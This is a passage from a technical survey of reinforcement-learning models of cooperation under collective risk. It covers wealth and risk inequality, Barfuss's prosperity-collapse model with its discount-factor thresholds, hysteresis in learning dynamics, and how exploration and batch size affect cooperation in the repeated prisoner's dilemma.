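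Inequality also changes the effect of group size. At a risk of 30%, with the target always set at half of what an average group could contribute, the success rate of equal populations fell from 85% in pairs to about 40% in groups of 20, while that of unequal populations stayed near 50%. Larger groups are harder to coordinate, but in unequal populations they are also more likely to include a rich member, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

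At risks of 30% and above, rich learners contributed 60–80% of the time and poor learners 40–50%. In the Barcelona experiment, by contrast, the poorest people gave the largest share of their money. Poor learners also lost a larger share of their wealth to disasters, so the game widened the initial inequality, especially at high risk.

As the risk rose, agents contributed more and groups succeeded more often, but agents did not become wealthier because the additional successes did not make up for the more frequent disasters among the groups that failed.

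### Why these learners keep contributing

Universal refusal is an equilibrium here too, but Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, found no populations that reached it, even when the agents initially preferred to refuse. They suggest that in a large population, where many agents change their behaviour at once, an agent can't easily discover that it would gain by refusing alone.

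The learning rule offers a simpler explanation. Since payoffs are never positive, each loss lowers the propensity of the action that the agent has just used. Forgetting meanwhile pulls the propensity of a neglected action back up towards zero, so the agent eventually tries it again. The two forces balance when both actions cost the agent about the same in total. Suppose it contributes in a fraction f of its games and loses a on average when it contributes and b when it refuses. Then f × a ≈ (1 − f) × b, which gives

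f ≈ b / (a + b)

If an agent's group always fails and the risk is 50%, the agent loses 0.602 on average when it refuses to contribute and 0.707 when it contributes. It therefore contributes about 46% of the time, although contributing never prevents the failure. When all agents face a 50% risk and learn together, the formula predicts that they contribute about 57% of the time, compared with about 60% in the simulations. The formula does not include population size.

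The result also depends on where the modeller sets the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change a rational player's choices. But if it made all the payoffs positive, each use of an action would raise its propensity, and these learners would tend to get stuck with whichever action they happened to use most early on. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that learning in itself protects a population from universal refusal.

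Merhej and colleagues also report that the agents' learned behavior is not an equilibrium, because any single agent would do better to refuse every time. At a risk of 50%, with the others contributing 60% of the time, this is true if payoffs are measured in money. An agent that always refuses keeps 88.9% of its wealth on average, compared with 87.3% for one that always contributes. But the agents learn from logarithmic payoffs, which give large losses more weight, and by that measure always contributing is better, with a loss of 0.158 compared with 0.191 for always refusing. Under either measure, an agent that mixes the two actions could do better by sticking to one.

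### When some agents are safer than others

In the same paper, Merhej and colleagues gave all agents equal wealth but unequal exposure to the disaster. When a group misses the target, half of the agents face a risk of r + δ and the other half r − δ, so the average risk stays at r. The learning rule, population, group size and training length are the same as before.

With an average risk of 50%, the success rate fell as the gap in risk between the two halves widened. Low-risk agents lose less by refusing to contribute, so they learn to contribute less often, and more groups miss the target. High-risk agents then suffer more disasters after refusing, which pushes them to contribute more. But they also suffer more disasters after contributing, because too few others do, and this pushes them to contribute less. As a result, their contributions rise by less than the low-risk agents' contributions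 fall.

In the extreme case, half of the agents are certain to suffer if the group fails and the others face no risk. The safe agents almost never contribute. An exposed agent then loses 1.00 on average if it refuses and 0.73 if it contributes, so the formula predicts that it contributes 58% of the time. The simulation gives the same rate, which is no higher than when everyone faces a 50% risk. Even if the exposed agents always contributed, about a third of the groups would fail because they have fewer than three exposed members.

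Merhej and colleagues then added payments from exposed agents to safe ones. Whenever a group reaches the target, each exposed agent pays 20% of its initial wealth, twice the cost of a contribution. The safe agents that contributed share these payments equally. In a group with three agents of each kind, a safe agent that contributes gets back twice what it gave.

| | Exposed agents contribute | Safe agents contribute | Groups that reach the target |
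|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces a 50% risk | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Half face certain loss, half face none | 58% | almost never | 27% |
| The same, with payments | about 50% | almost always | 96% |

Both exposed and safe agents gain from the scheme. After paying, exposed agents keep 72% of their wealth on average, compared with 49% without the scheme, and safe agents end up with 109%. However, Merhej and colleagues assume that an agreement is already in place and agents cannot refuse to pay, so the simulation does not show whether learners would reach such a deal by themselves.

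Smaller differences in risk do less damage. When the average risk was 70%, even agents with risks of 40% and 100% learned to contribute enough that the success rate changed little. When the average was 50%, setting agents' risks up to 40 points above and below it barely changed the population's total wealth, although more groups failed, because low-risk agents saved about as much on contributions as high-risk agents lost to disasters.

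People can also disagree about a risk that is the same for everyone. In the longer 2022 paper, Merhej and colleagues trained half of the agents on an overestimate of the risk and half on an underestimate, then measured the results at the true risk. Errors of 10 percentage points made almost no difference when the true risk was 30% or more. When it was 10%, agents trained as if there were no risk contributed 3% of the time, and those trained as if the risk were 20% contributed about 45%.

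Larger errors reduced success, and both halves ended up about equally badly off, because the complacent agents contributed less but suffered the same disasters. When agents mostly played with others who shared their beliefs, the complacent agents failed more often and became poorer than the rest, although both halves contributed about as much as before.

### When nobody knows how long the game will last

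The agents described so far decide only once per game. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based reinforcement learning*, simulated the ten-round version with every amount halved, so each agent starts with 20 units and a group of six needs 60 to reach the target.

These agents use a form of Q-learning without discounting, with a learning rate of 0.09. Each agent estimates the value of every possible contribution in each round, updates its estimates after each batch of games, and chooses contributions with higher estimates more often. The temperature, set at 0.1, determines how strongly it favours them. Each population has 50 agents and trains for 10,000 learning steps of 1,000 games each, or about 1.2 million games per agent.

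Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested the agents in groups that mixed members of ten separately trained populations. Mixing matters because agents can adapt to their usual partners. Agents trained in populations of only six always played with the same partners, and they coordinated much less well with unfamiliar ones.

No group reached the target at risks below 50%. The success rate climbed steeply as the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and almost every group succeeded at higher risks. The turning point matches the theoretical prediction. Agents were worst off in the transition range, where many of them contributed but groups still often failed.

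At high risk, groups in the model succeed more often than those in the experiments that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used for comparison, where 50–65% of groups succeeded at a risk of 90%. The model is closer to the later results from Barcelona and Bonn. Its training is meant to represent the habits people bring to an experiment, not what they learn during it.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues made the ending uncertain by drawing the number of rounds at random while keeping the average at ten. With moderate uncertainty, a game lasts at least eight rounds and has a two-in-three chance of continuing after the eighth and each later round. With high uncertainty, the minimum is six rounds and the chance of continuing is four in five. If an agent delays its contribution, the game may end before it contributes.

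When agents did not know how long the game would last, groups succeeded less often at high risk than when they did know, and the risk had to be higher before most groups succeeded. Fewer agents gave exactly an equal share, and more gave either less or more. In successful groups, many agents gave more in the first half of the game than in the second. An uncertain target also lowered success and led agents to give too little or too much, but it did not produce the same shift towards early contributions.

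Fernández Domingos and colleagues found similar patterns in an earlier experiment with people. When the ending was uncertain, fewer players gave an equal share, and players in successful groups gave more when the others had given more. The simulated agents appear to reciprocate in the same way, since their contributions rise and fall with what the rest of the group gave in the previous round.

But these agents can't reciprocate, because their choices depend only on the round number. If everyone gives a lot early on and little later, each agent's contributions will correlate with the group's even though nobody is responding to anyone. The model therefore reproduces the timing of human contributions and their uneven distribution, but it does not explain why people reciprocate.

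### Compared with rational players and imitators

Below a risk of 50%, refusing to contribute is risk-dominant in the ten-round game, and most agents gave less than an equal share. By contrast, Merhej and colleagues' agents contributed more than was good for them at a risk of 10%, since a contribution costs 10% of an agent's wealth and the disaster it might prevent costs only 7% on average. An equal share of the target is also much larger in the ten-round game, at half of an agent's wealth, than in Merhej and colleagues' game, where it is only 5% if the agents take turns contributing.

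Merhej and colleagues compared their learners with a rational benchmark that treats each class of agents as a single player. All rich agents contribute with one probability and all poor agents with another, and neither class could gain by changing its own. In this benchmark, the rich always contribute when the risk is 30% or higher, while the poor never contribute more than 40% of the time. The learners divided the burden more evenly but reached the target less often. The benchmark favors cooperation because it assumes that the members of a class always act together. An agent considering refusal must therefore account for its whole class refusing too, and universal refusal never appeared as a solution.

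Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, applied the same method to unequal risk and added a second benchmark that preserves as much of the population's wealth as possible. When the gap in risk is wide, low-risk agents should contribute under this benchmark, to protect the others, but should stop contributing under the self-interested one. The low-risk learners stopped, and the high-risk learners contributed less than even the self-interested benchmark required.

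Imitation tends to spread refusal, because refusers do better than the contributors in their own group. An independent learner instead compares the results of its own games, and may notice that it did better when it contributed. In a public goods game without a disaster, *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) found that cooperation emerged at a much lower return on contributions with Q-learning than with imitation. But the Q-learning agents could see whether contributors or refusers were more common around them, and this extra information may account for part of the difference.

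Learning from one's own results does not always increase cooperation, though. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, mixed learners with imitators and found that the learners raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was strong but lowered it when the temptation was weak. The effect of inequality also depends on how agents learn. Merhej and colleagues cite an evolutionary model in which unequal wealth helps a population cooperate if rich and poor copy each other, but reduces cooperation if agents copy only their own class. Inequality also reduced cooperation among their own learners, who do not copy anyone, in groups of six.

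The simulations tested the rules of the game much more thoroughly than the learning process. Fernández Domingos and colleagues varied the size of the population and the group, the number of possible contributions, the cost of the target and all three kinds of uncertainty, but kept the learning rate at 0.09 and the temperature at 0.1. Merhej and colleagues checked that the effect of wealth inequality persisted when payoffs were simple amounts of money and when all agents updated at the same time. They kept the forgetting parameter at 0.001 throughout and had each agent play at least 30,000 games. Neither team reported how quickly its agents learned to avoid disaster, or how many disasters they went through first.

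## When defection can push the world into a worse state

In the simulations of collective-risk games so far, a group that fails loses money and the next game starts afresh. If defection can damage the world for a long time, an agent that defects today may still be worse off many steps later. Barfuss's two-state example, with a prosperous state and a degraded one, comes from the model of climate cooperation in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020).

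### The model

In the prosperous state, N agents play a public goods game. Each cooperator pays c into a pot, which grows by a factor f and is split evenly among all N agents. If N_c agents cooperate and N_d defect, the rewards are

cooperator: f c N_c / N − c

defector: f c N_c / N

and the probability that the world collapses at that step is

(N_d / N) × q_c

The collapse leverage q_c is the probability of collapse when everyone defects. In the degraded state, the agents' actions have no effect, and the world recovers with probability q_r at each step. Every agent gets a payoff of m, which is normally negative, at every step that starts or ends in the degraded state. The published example uses N = 2, f = 1.2, c = 5, m = −5, q_c = 0.2 and q_r = 0.01.

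An agent's strategy can depend only on the current state of the world. The agents can't recognise each other, remember who defected or make agreements. If the world never changed, such agents would always defect, because their actions now couldn't affect their later rewards. Cooperation in repeated games usually depends on reciprocity, where players cooperate with those who have cooperated before. Here the collapse takes the place of the other players' retaliation. A defector raises the risk of a disaster that will harm it as much as anyone else, so it can have a reason to cooperate even if no other agent observes what it does.

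### How patient the agents must be

Two calculations show when this reason is strong enough. The first asks whether an agent would gain by defecting once if both agents otherwise always cooperate in the prosperous state. Let D be how much more the prosperous state is worth to an agent than the degraded one, counting all discounted future rewards. The agent gets 1 per step in the prosperous state and −5 in the degraded one, a difference of 6. After each degraded step, the world stays degraded with probability 0.99, so

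D = 6 + 0.99γD, which gives D = 6 / (1 − 0.99γ)

Defecting once raises the agent's expected reward at that step from 1 to 2.2, a gain of 1.2. It also creates a 10% chance of starting the next step in the degraded state, which costs 0.1γD on average. Cooperation is self-enforcing if this cost is at least 1.2:

0.6γ ≥ 1.2 (1 − 0.99γ), or γ ≥ 0.671

Testing a single defection is enough, because if no single one pays, no longer series of them does either.

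In the second calculation, both agents always defect. An agent's expected reward in the prosperous state is now −1, only 4 better than in the degraded state, and prosperity itself ends with probability 0.2 at each step. The difference in value is therefore

D = 4 / (1 − 0.79γ)

Cooperating once lowers the agent's expected reward by 1.3, from −1 to −2.3, and lowers the risk of collapse by 10 percentage points. This is worthwhile if 0.1γD is above 1.3, which requires γ > 0.911. The general formulas in *Dynamic Interactions*, a university lecture on the model (Barfuss, 2024), give the same two thresholds.

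Below 0.671, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the first section's calculation with immediate payoffs suggested. Between 0.671 and 0.911, they are in a stag hunt, in which both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. Above 0.911, an agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Barfuss calls this last case a comedy of the commons, in contrast to the tragedy. In all three cases, the agents care only about their own rewards.

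### How bad the collapse must be

The thresholds change considerably with the size of the loss. The following table gives them for other values of m, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Reward per step in the degraded state | Cooperation is an equilibrium above | Defection stops being one above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | never |
| −2 | 0.840 | never |
| −5 | 0.671 | 0.911 |
| −10 | 0.390 | 0.559 |

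At a reward of −17 or worse, even an agent with γ = 0 keeps cooperating if the other agent does, because defecting risks an immediate collapse.

The entries marked "never" are cases where patience isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. An agent facing a constant defector can't prevent the collapse. Cooperating only doubles the average wait from five steps to ten, and the agent loses 2 at nearly every one of those steps. If the degraded state isn't bad enough, the extra time in prosperity doesn't make up for that loss, even for an agent that hardly discounts the future.

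The two thresholds also depend on how long the degraded state lasts. If it lasted ten steps on average instead of 100, they would be 0.714 and 0.992. With an average of five steps, defection would remain an equilibrium at every discount factor. Making the degraded state permanent would lower the thresholds only to 0.667 and 0.903, since agents with discount factors this low give little weight to anything a hundred steps away.

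In another regime of the model, the agents do better by letting the world collapse than by cooperating to prevent it. Barfuss's lecture labels this regime "collapse avoidance suboptimal" and places it at positive values of m, where agents are rewarded in the degraded state. With the example's other numbers and γ = 0.75, the regime requires m to exceed about 2, twice what each agent gets from mutual cooperation. It can't arise in this example if collapse is a real loss, because two defectors earn nothing in the prosperous state and so have no gains to offset their losses after the collapse.

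### A distant collapse

To apply the model to climate change, Barfuss treats each step as one year. If two agents always defect, the collapse comes after 50 years on average (q_c = 0.02), and recovery takes 10,000 years (q_r = 0.0001). The return on contributions stays at 1.2 and their cost at 5.

If m is again −5, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.970 and defection stops being one at 0.995. These correspond to discount rates of about 3.1% and 0.5% a year. Agents therefore need much more patience per step when the collapse is distant than they did in the earlier example. But once they are patient enough, defection is not an equilibrium even with a distant collapse, because the bad years after the collapse far outnumber the good years before it.

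A severe enough collapse can make up for the delay. If the degraded state reduced each agent's payoff by 50 a year instead of 5, the thresholds would drop to about 0.74 and 0.76. If the loss is below about 4 a year, defection remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. An agent that cooperates alone delays the expected collapse from 50 years to 100. It avoids the loss for those 50 extra years but gives up 2 a year for 100 years, so it breaks even at a loss of 4 a year.

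These numbers illustrate how the parts of the model interact. A government can't use them to choose a discount rate, because the cost of cooperating and the loss from collapse are in arbitrary units and the model represents all of humanity with only two agents.

### More agents

Adding agents makes cooperation harder. Each defector adds only q_c/N to the probability of collapse, while an agent that cooperates still pays nearly the full cost c and gets back only the fraction f/N of what it puts in. Repeating the first calculation for N agents, with the numbers of the two-agent example, gives these thresholds:

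| Agents | Universal cooperation is an equilibrium above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.671 |
| 3 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.982 |
| 25 | 0.9997 |
| 26 or more | never |

With three or more agents, universal defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so there is no comedy of the commons at this level of loss.

A larger loss can restore cooperation, as Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) explains in summarising the original study: the more actors there are, the more severe the collapse has to be before they will cooperate. At γ = 0.9, universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the degraded state costs each agent about 0.9 per step in a group of two, 22 in a group of ten and 265 in a group of 100. In large groups the required loss is close to

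N × c [1 − γ(1 − q_r)] / [q_c (1 + γq_r)]

which is 2.7 times the number of agents here. The factor f has dropped out. In a large group, raising the return on contributions barely changes an agent's choice, because the agent's own share of the return on its contribution is so small.

These results depend largely on the assumption that each defector's effect shrinks as the group grows. The assumption fits a world where a fixed total of emissions is divided among more and more countries. It would fail if each agent had the same power to cause a collapse regardless of the group's size.

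The agents also need to agree about the danger. If two agents have a discount factor of 0.8, but one doesn't believe that defection can cause a collapse, that agent defects. The other would need a discount factor above 0.911 to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile, so it defects too, even though it understands the risk. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change could threaten global agreements, and the model contains a simple way for this to happen.

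### A shared world is enough

In the public goods game, agents affect each other's rewards directly as well as through the state of the world. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) removed the direct effect in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* and found that the shared environment alone can produce several kinds of game, some favourable to cooperation and others not.

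The model appears in *Ex | Dynamic Interactions*, an exercise from Barfuss's lecture course. Two agents each choose between conserving a resource and using it intensively, and each keeps all the immediate benefits of its own choice. Intensive use yields more but raises the probability of collapse. In the exercise, intensive use yields 1, conserving yields 0.5, and the degraded state yields 0. The probability of recovery is 10% per step, and the probability of collapse is left open. Solving for the discount factors at which the incentives change gives the following ranges.

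| Risk of collapse per step if both use intensively | The pair does better by using intensively | Prisoner's dilemma | Two unequal or rival equilibria | Conserving is always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.81 | 0.81–0.98 | stag hunt above 0.98 | never |
| 40% | below 0.34 | 0.34–0.81 | stag hunt, 0.81–0.91 | above 0.91 |
| 60% | never | below 0.37 | chicken, 0.37–0.61 | above 0.61 |

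In this version, impatient agents can prefer to risk the collapse, even though it is a loss, because using the resource intensively is profitable until the collapse comes. In the public goods version, mutual defection brought no such profit.

At a collapse risk of 60%, the game changes from a stag hunt to chicken. When the other agent conserves, an agent with γ = 0.5 still gains by using the resource intensively. But when the other uses it intensively, the world is already so fragile that the agent does better by conserving. The danger then protects the resource only partly, since one agent conserves while the other uses it intensively.

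### Learning without luck

The thresholds show which outcomes can last, but not which one a pair of learners will reach when there are two. To study this, Barfuss uses equations that describe how agents would learn if every update reflected the average result of an action and not a single lucky or unlucky experience. If X(s, a) is the probability that an agent takes action a in state s, the update is

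new X(s, a) = X(s, a) × exp[η δ(s, a)] / Z

Here δ(s, a) is the average difference between what action a turns out to be worth and what the agent expected, η is an effective learning rate, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The averages account for the other agent's current strategy and the chances of collapse and recovery.

With two actions, the rule multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp[η(Q_C − Q_D)] at every step, where Q_C and Q_D are the average long-run values of cooperating and defecting. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time, with γ = 0.75 and η = 0.1. Defecting is then worth 0.128 more than cooperating, so each agent's probability of cooperating drops to about 49.7% in one step. That makes cooperating less attractive to the other agent, and both keep moving towards defection.

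Barfuss gives three ways in which real learners could come close to following the averaged equations. They could store a very large number of experiences and learn from all of them at once, keep their strategies fixed for long periods between updates, or have an accurate model of the world and of how the other agent currently behaves. Ordinary Q-learners do none of these things, and chance can lead them to a different outcome. Under the averaged equations, a given starting point always leads to the same outcome, so one can map the basins of attraction without averaging over thousands of noisy runs.

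The basins follow the same pattern as in the airlines' stag hunt. An agent gains by cooperating if the other's probability of cooperating is above a certain level y. In the published example, this level solves

13 − 14.27γ − (1 + 3.71γ)y + 0.1γy² = 0

Setting y to 1 gives the earlier threshold of 0.671, and setting it to 0 gives 0.911. If both agents start on the same side of y, the outcome is certain. Otherwise, it depends on which agent changes faster. The next table again assumes that both starting points are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

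| Discount factor | y | Starts certain to end in cooperation | Starts certain to end in defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 2% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 15% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 36% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 21% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 93% | 0.1% |

The value at 0.75 matches the unstable point near 0.615 that Barfuss found by running the learning equations backwards. He also shows that if one agent starts out cooperating 95% of the time, both end up cooperating as long as the other starts above about 16.5%, which is far below y. This happens because the second agent learns to cooperate before the first stops cooperating.

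### Why the simulations show a narrower range

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, ran these equations from 250 random starting points at each of 31 discount factors. They report that all starting points led to defection when the discount factor was below about 0.7 and to cooperation when it was above about 0.85. Between those values, both outcomes were possible. The calculation above gives 0.671 and 0.911 for these limits.

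The two results are compatible because one of the basins is tiny near the calculated limits. At 0.6875, one of the values Barfuss, Flack and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of starting points are certain to lead to cooperation, or about two in 250. At 0.875, about 1.5% are certain to lead to defection. So few exceptions would hardly affect the averages and quartiles they use to show the transition. Therefore, 0.7 and 0.85 mark roughly where the less common outcome becomes rare, and it becomes impossible only at 0.671 or 0.911.

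At a discount factor of 0.88, learners that start from random points almost always end up cooperating. But a pair that has already learned to defect will not leave that equilibrium on its own, because defecting is still each agent's best response to the other. This difference could matter to someone designing a group of learners.

### Slower learning near the boundary

Learning slows down near the border between the basins. With γ = 0.75 and one agent's starting probability set at 95%, Barfuss varied the other's in very small steps. Starts of 16.47584% and 16.47587% led to opposite outcomes. In both runs, the agents first approached the unstable point, where cooperating and defecting are worth almost the same and there is little to learn from. They seemed to have settled after about 180 steps, and stayed there for more than 200 more before the two runs diverged.

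Complex systems researchers call this critical slowing down. Learning from these starting points took about ten times as long as from a start near full cooperation and about four times as long as from one near full defection. An observer who stopped the simulation when the agents' behaviour levelled off would have wrongly recorded a stable compromise. Albrecht and colleagues warn that judging convergence by watching rewards can lead to this kind of error.

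Changing the discount factor, γ, has a similar effect. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues found that learning at around 0.75 took about twice as long as at low discount factors and about ten times as long as at high ones. The comparison with high discount factors needs care because the code for this experiment computes the value of an action as the plain sum of discounted future rewards, which grows as γ approaches 1. Larger values produce larger updates, so patient agents learn faster for a reason unrelated to their distance from the boundary.

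At γ = 0.99, with both agents close to full cooperation, cooperating is worth about 29 more than defecting. At γ = 0.01, with both close to full defection, defecting is worth only about 1.3 more than cooperating. Multiplying all values by 1 − γ puts them on the same scale as the rewards, which shrinks the first gap to about 0.29 and leaves the second near 1.3. The patient agents would then learn more slowly than the impatient ones. Learning does slow down near the boundary, but how much it slows relative to learning at high discount factors depends on whether the values are rescaled.

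Barfuss, Flack and colleagues suggest using such slowdowns as an early warning that a group of learners is near a tipping point. Anyone using this warning would need to distinguish slow learning near a tipping point from slow learning due to small rewards or a low learning rate.

### Hysteresis

In another experiment, Barfuss raised the discount factor from 0.6 to just under 0.9 in steps of 0.005 and then lowered it again while the agents kept learning, with up to 2,500 learning steps at each value. The agents began as defectors and switched abruptly to cooperation at about 0.83. On the way down, they kept cooperating until about 0.71 (rounded to 0.7 in the main paper), where they switched back just as abruptly. Between these two values, their behavior depended on where the discount factor had been before, an effect called hysteresis.

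The experiment needed a different kind of learner. In the update rule above, an action's new probability is a multiple of its old one, so an agent that has almost stopped cooperating can take extremely long to start again. Barfuss therefore used a version of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that judges an action by what the agent actually does next and not by the best it could do. These agents never stop exploring. Their odds of cooperating settle where

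ln[X_C / X_D] = 60 (1 − γ)(Q_C − Q_D)

The number 60 sets how strongly the agents favour the better action, and Barfuss chose it by trial and error.

Exploration explains why the agents abandon defection at a discount factor of 0.83 instead of 0.911. Solving this equation for γ = 0.83 gives a resting point at which each agent still cooperates about 6% of the time. Those occasional contributions make the prosperous state last longer and yield higher rewards, so the other agent has slightly more reason to protect it. At 0.835 there is no resting point near defection, and the agents move all the way to cooperation. As the discount factor falls, occasional defections similarly undermine cooperation before γ reaches 0.671. The equation has a resting point near full cooperation at 0.71 but not at 0.705, which agrees with the simulation.

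The two tipping points therefore depend on these particular learners as well as on the game. Agents that explored less would keep their old behaviour over a wider range, up to the limits of 0.671 and 0.911. Because of hysteresis, a temporary increase in how much the agents value the future could cause a lasting shift from defection to cooperation, and a temporary decrease could cause a lasting shift back to defection.

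All of these simulations have two identical agents and a predefined action called "cooperate". Barfuss, Flack and colleagues expect the same phenomena in larger multi-agent systems, but say the conditions for this are an open question. Learners also do not always settle into fixed behaviour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could remember the previous round, three of Barfuss's 500 random starts had not reached a resting point after 2,500 steps. He found no such behaviour in the collapse model.

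### When agents can't tell which state they are in

So far, the agents have always known whether the world was prosperous or degraded. In the published example, losing this information would not change their incentives. Their actions in the degraded state have no effect, so an agent that can't tell the states apart loses nothing by cooperating in both, and the thresholds stay at 0.671 and 0.911.

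However, losing the information can be disastrous for a learner. An independent Q-learner with a small learning rate that sees the same thing in both states keeps only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. After every step, it adds the same discounted future value, γ max Q, to the reward, whichever action it took and whichever state followed. The future therefore cancels out when it compares the two actions, leaving only the average immediate reward, which is higher for defecting in the prosperous state and the same for both actions in the degraded one. Such an agent learns to defect no matter how patient it is, because it attributes the long run of losses after a collapse equally to both actions.

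A little memory would solve the problem in this example. A reward of −5 almost always means that the world is still degraded, so an agent that used its last reward could nearly always tell which state it was in. Damage that builds up unseen would be harder to learn from, since it might not affect the rewards until much later.

Poor information doesn't always reduce cooperation. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners with only a partial view of their environment came to cooperate because their picture of it was inaccurate. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* compares players who know the current state with players who don't, in games where players can also respond to what others did before. Earlier models, in which everyone knew the state, had shown that a changing environment can support cooperation even when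 each state on its own would discourage it. The comparison shows that in some games cooperation emerges only when players know the state, while in others players cooperate most when they don't.

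## Learning rates, exploration and chance

The averaged equations of the collapse model leave out chance. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much chance matters in a simpler game without a disaster. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each remembers what both did in the previous round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In one of the two versions studied, a lone defector gets T = 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets S = −0.2.

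An agent with this memory can be in four situations and needs an action for each, so it has 16 possible strategies, and two agents have 256 pairs of strategies. Only three of these pairs are stable when exploration is rare. In the first, both agents always defect. In the second, both play grim trigger, cooperating only after a round in which both cooperated. In the third, both play win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating only after a round in which both did the same thing, even if both defected.

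Two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift recover from accidents much faster than two playing grim trigger. At an exploration rate of 1%, half of an agent's random choices are the ones it would have made anyway, so it does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes in 0.5% of rounds. Two agents playing grim trigger stop cooperating as soon as either slips, which happens about once in 100 rounds. They start again only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 40,000 rounds, so in the long run they cooperate only about 0.25% of the time. When one of two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift slips, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating.

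That one round of mutual defection is also what deters deliberate defection. Without exploration, an agent that defects once gets 1.5 instead of 1, and in the next round gets 0 instead of 1. It gains 0.5 now and loses γ later, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Barfuss and Meylahn's condition for any exploration rate ε is

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

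With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the numerator is 1 − 0.3ε. At ε = 0.01 the condition is γ > 0.997 / 1.9602, or about 0.51. At ε = 0.1 it is γ > 0.97 / 1.62, or about 0.60. Exploration raises the required γ because it shrinks the denominator more than the numerator. When accidental moves are common, the agents often miscoordinate anyway, so a deliberate defection has less effect on later play.

| Exploration rate | Grim trigger is stable for γ between | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ above |
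|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34 and 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.38 and 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.43 and 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.50 and 0.89 | 0.93 |

Above an exploration rate of about 33%, no discount factor makes win-stay, lose-shift stable. Always defecting is stable at every exploration rate and discount factor. The discount factor has an upper limit for grim trigger because a patient enough agent will find it worthwhile to try to escape mutual defection. It can cooperate in the hope that the other agent will do so by accident. This lowers its payoff by about 0.2 per round, but if it works, the pair may cooperate for a long time.

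### How often learners find the cooperative strategy

The stability of win-stay, lose-shift does not show how often learners arrive at it. Barfuss and Meylahn studied this question in three steps, adding one feature of real learning at a time.

The analysis begins with agents that have a learning rate of 1 and know everything about the game and each other's current strategy. Each agent immediately switches to the best reply to the other's current strategy. For any payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate, at most 4 of the 256 starting pairs of strategies (1.6%) lead to win-stay, lose-shift.

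Next, they lowered the learning rate but kept the perfect information. From 250 random starting points with γ = 0.99, up to 40–50% led to win-stay, lose-shift if the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting points led to constant defection. This is plausibly because the best reply to a partner that is still changing soon goes out of date, so an agent that moves only part of the way towards it makes a smaller mistake.

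In a final test, the agents learned from samples instead of perfect information. They kept their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, averaged what they had experienced, and then updated their strategies. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3, over 80% of 1,000 runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift. With perfect information, the same learning rate would have led to defection from most starting points.

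Chance can affect learning even in batches of thousands of rounds, because some experiences are rare. Two agents that defect except when exploring, which they do 10% of the time, both cooperate in only one round in 400, or about ten times in a batch of 4,096. In the next round, an agent cooperates again only one time in 20. Its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation therefore rests on about one experience every two batches. If the other agent happens to cooperate too, the estimate can jump.

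Such luck could in principle lead agents out of cooperation just as easily. But in the simulations, the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift kept rising, while the shares in the other two pairs rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that win-stay, lose-shift withstands noise better than the others, so that runs drift into it and stay, but they had no mathematical account of the noise to prove this. Part of the explanation is that grim trigger is not an equilibrium with these settings (γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1), so any run that reached it was bound to leave.

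Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and those that learned in batches needed on the order of 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn think a well-known 1990s experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between learners partly because its runs were too short and the learners explored too little.

Many combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and batch size ended with nearly all runs cooperating after two million rounds. An exploration rate of 0.3 gave little cooperation, which is unsurprising so close to the 33% limit, and an exploration rate of 0.03 slowed learning. Agents with higher learning rates reached cooperation sooner, though sometimes fewer of them reached it. With learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced cooperation reliably and quickly.

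### Batch size and risk dominance

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the random part of a Q-learner's update is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size B, so an agent needs four times as many samples to halve the noise. Batch size has a much stronger effect on behaviour, because an agent leaves an equilibrium only when an unusual run of luck reverses the order of its estimates, and the probability of that falls exponentially with B.

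They worked this out for a stag hunt, again without a disaster, in the limit of rare exploration. Apart from less important factors, the rates at which learners switch are

from defection to cooperation: exp{ −(B/α) [(P − S) / (R − S)]² }

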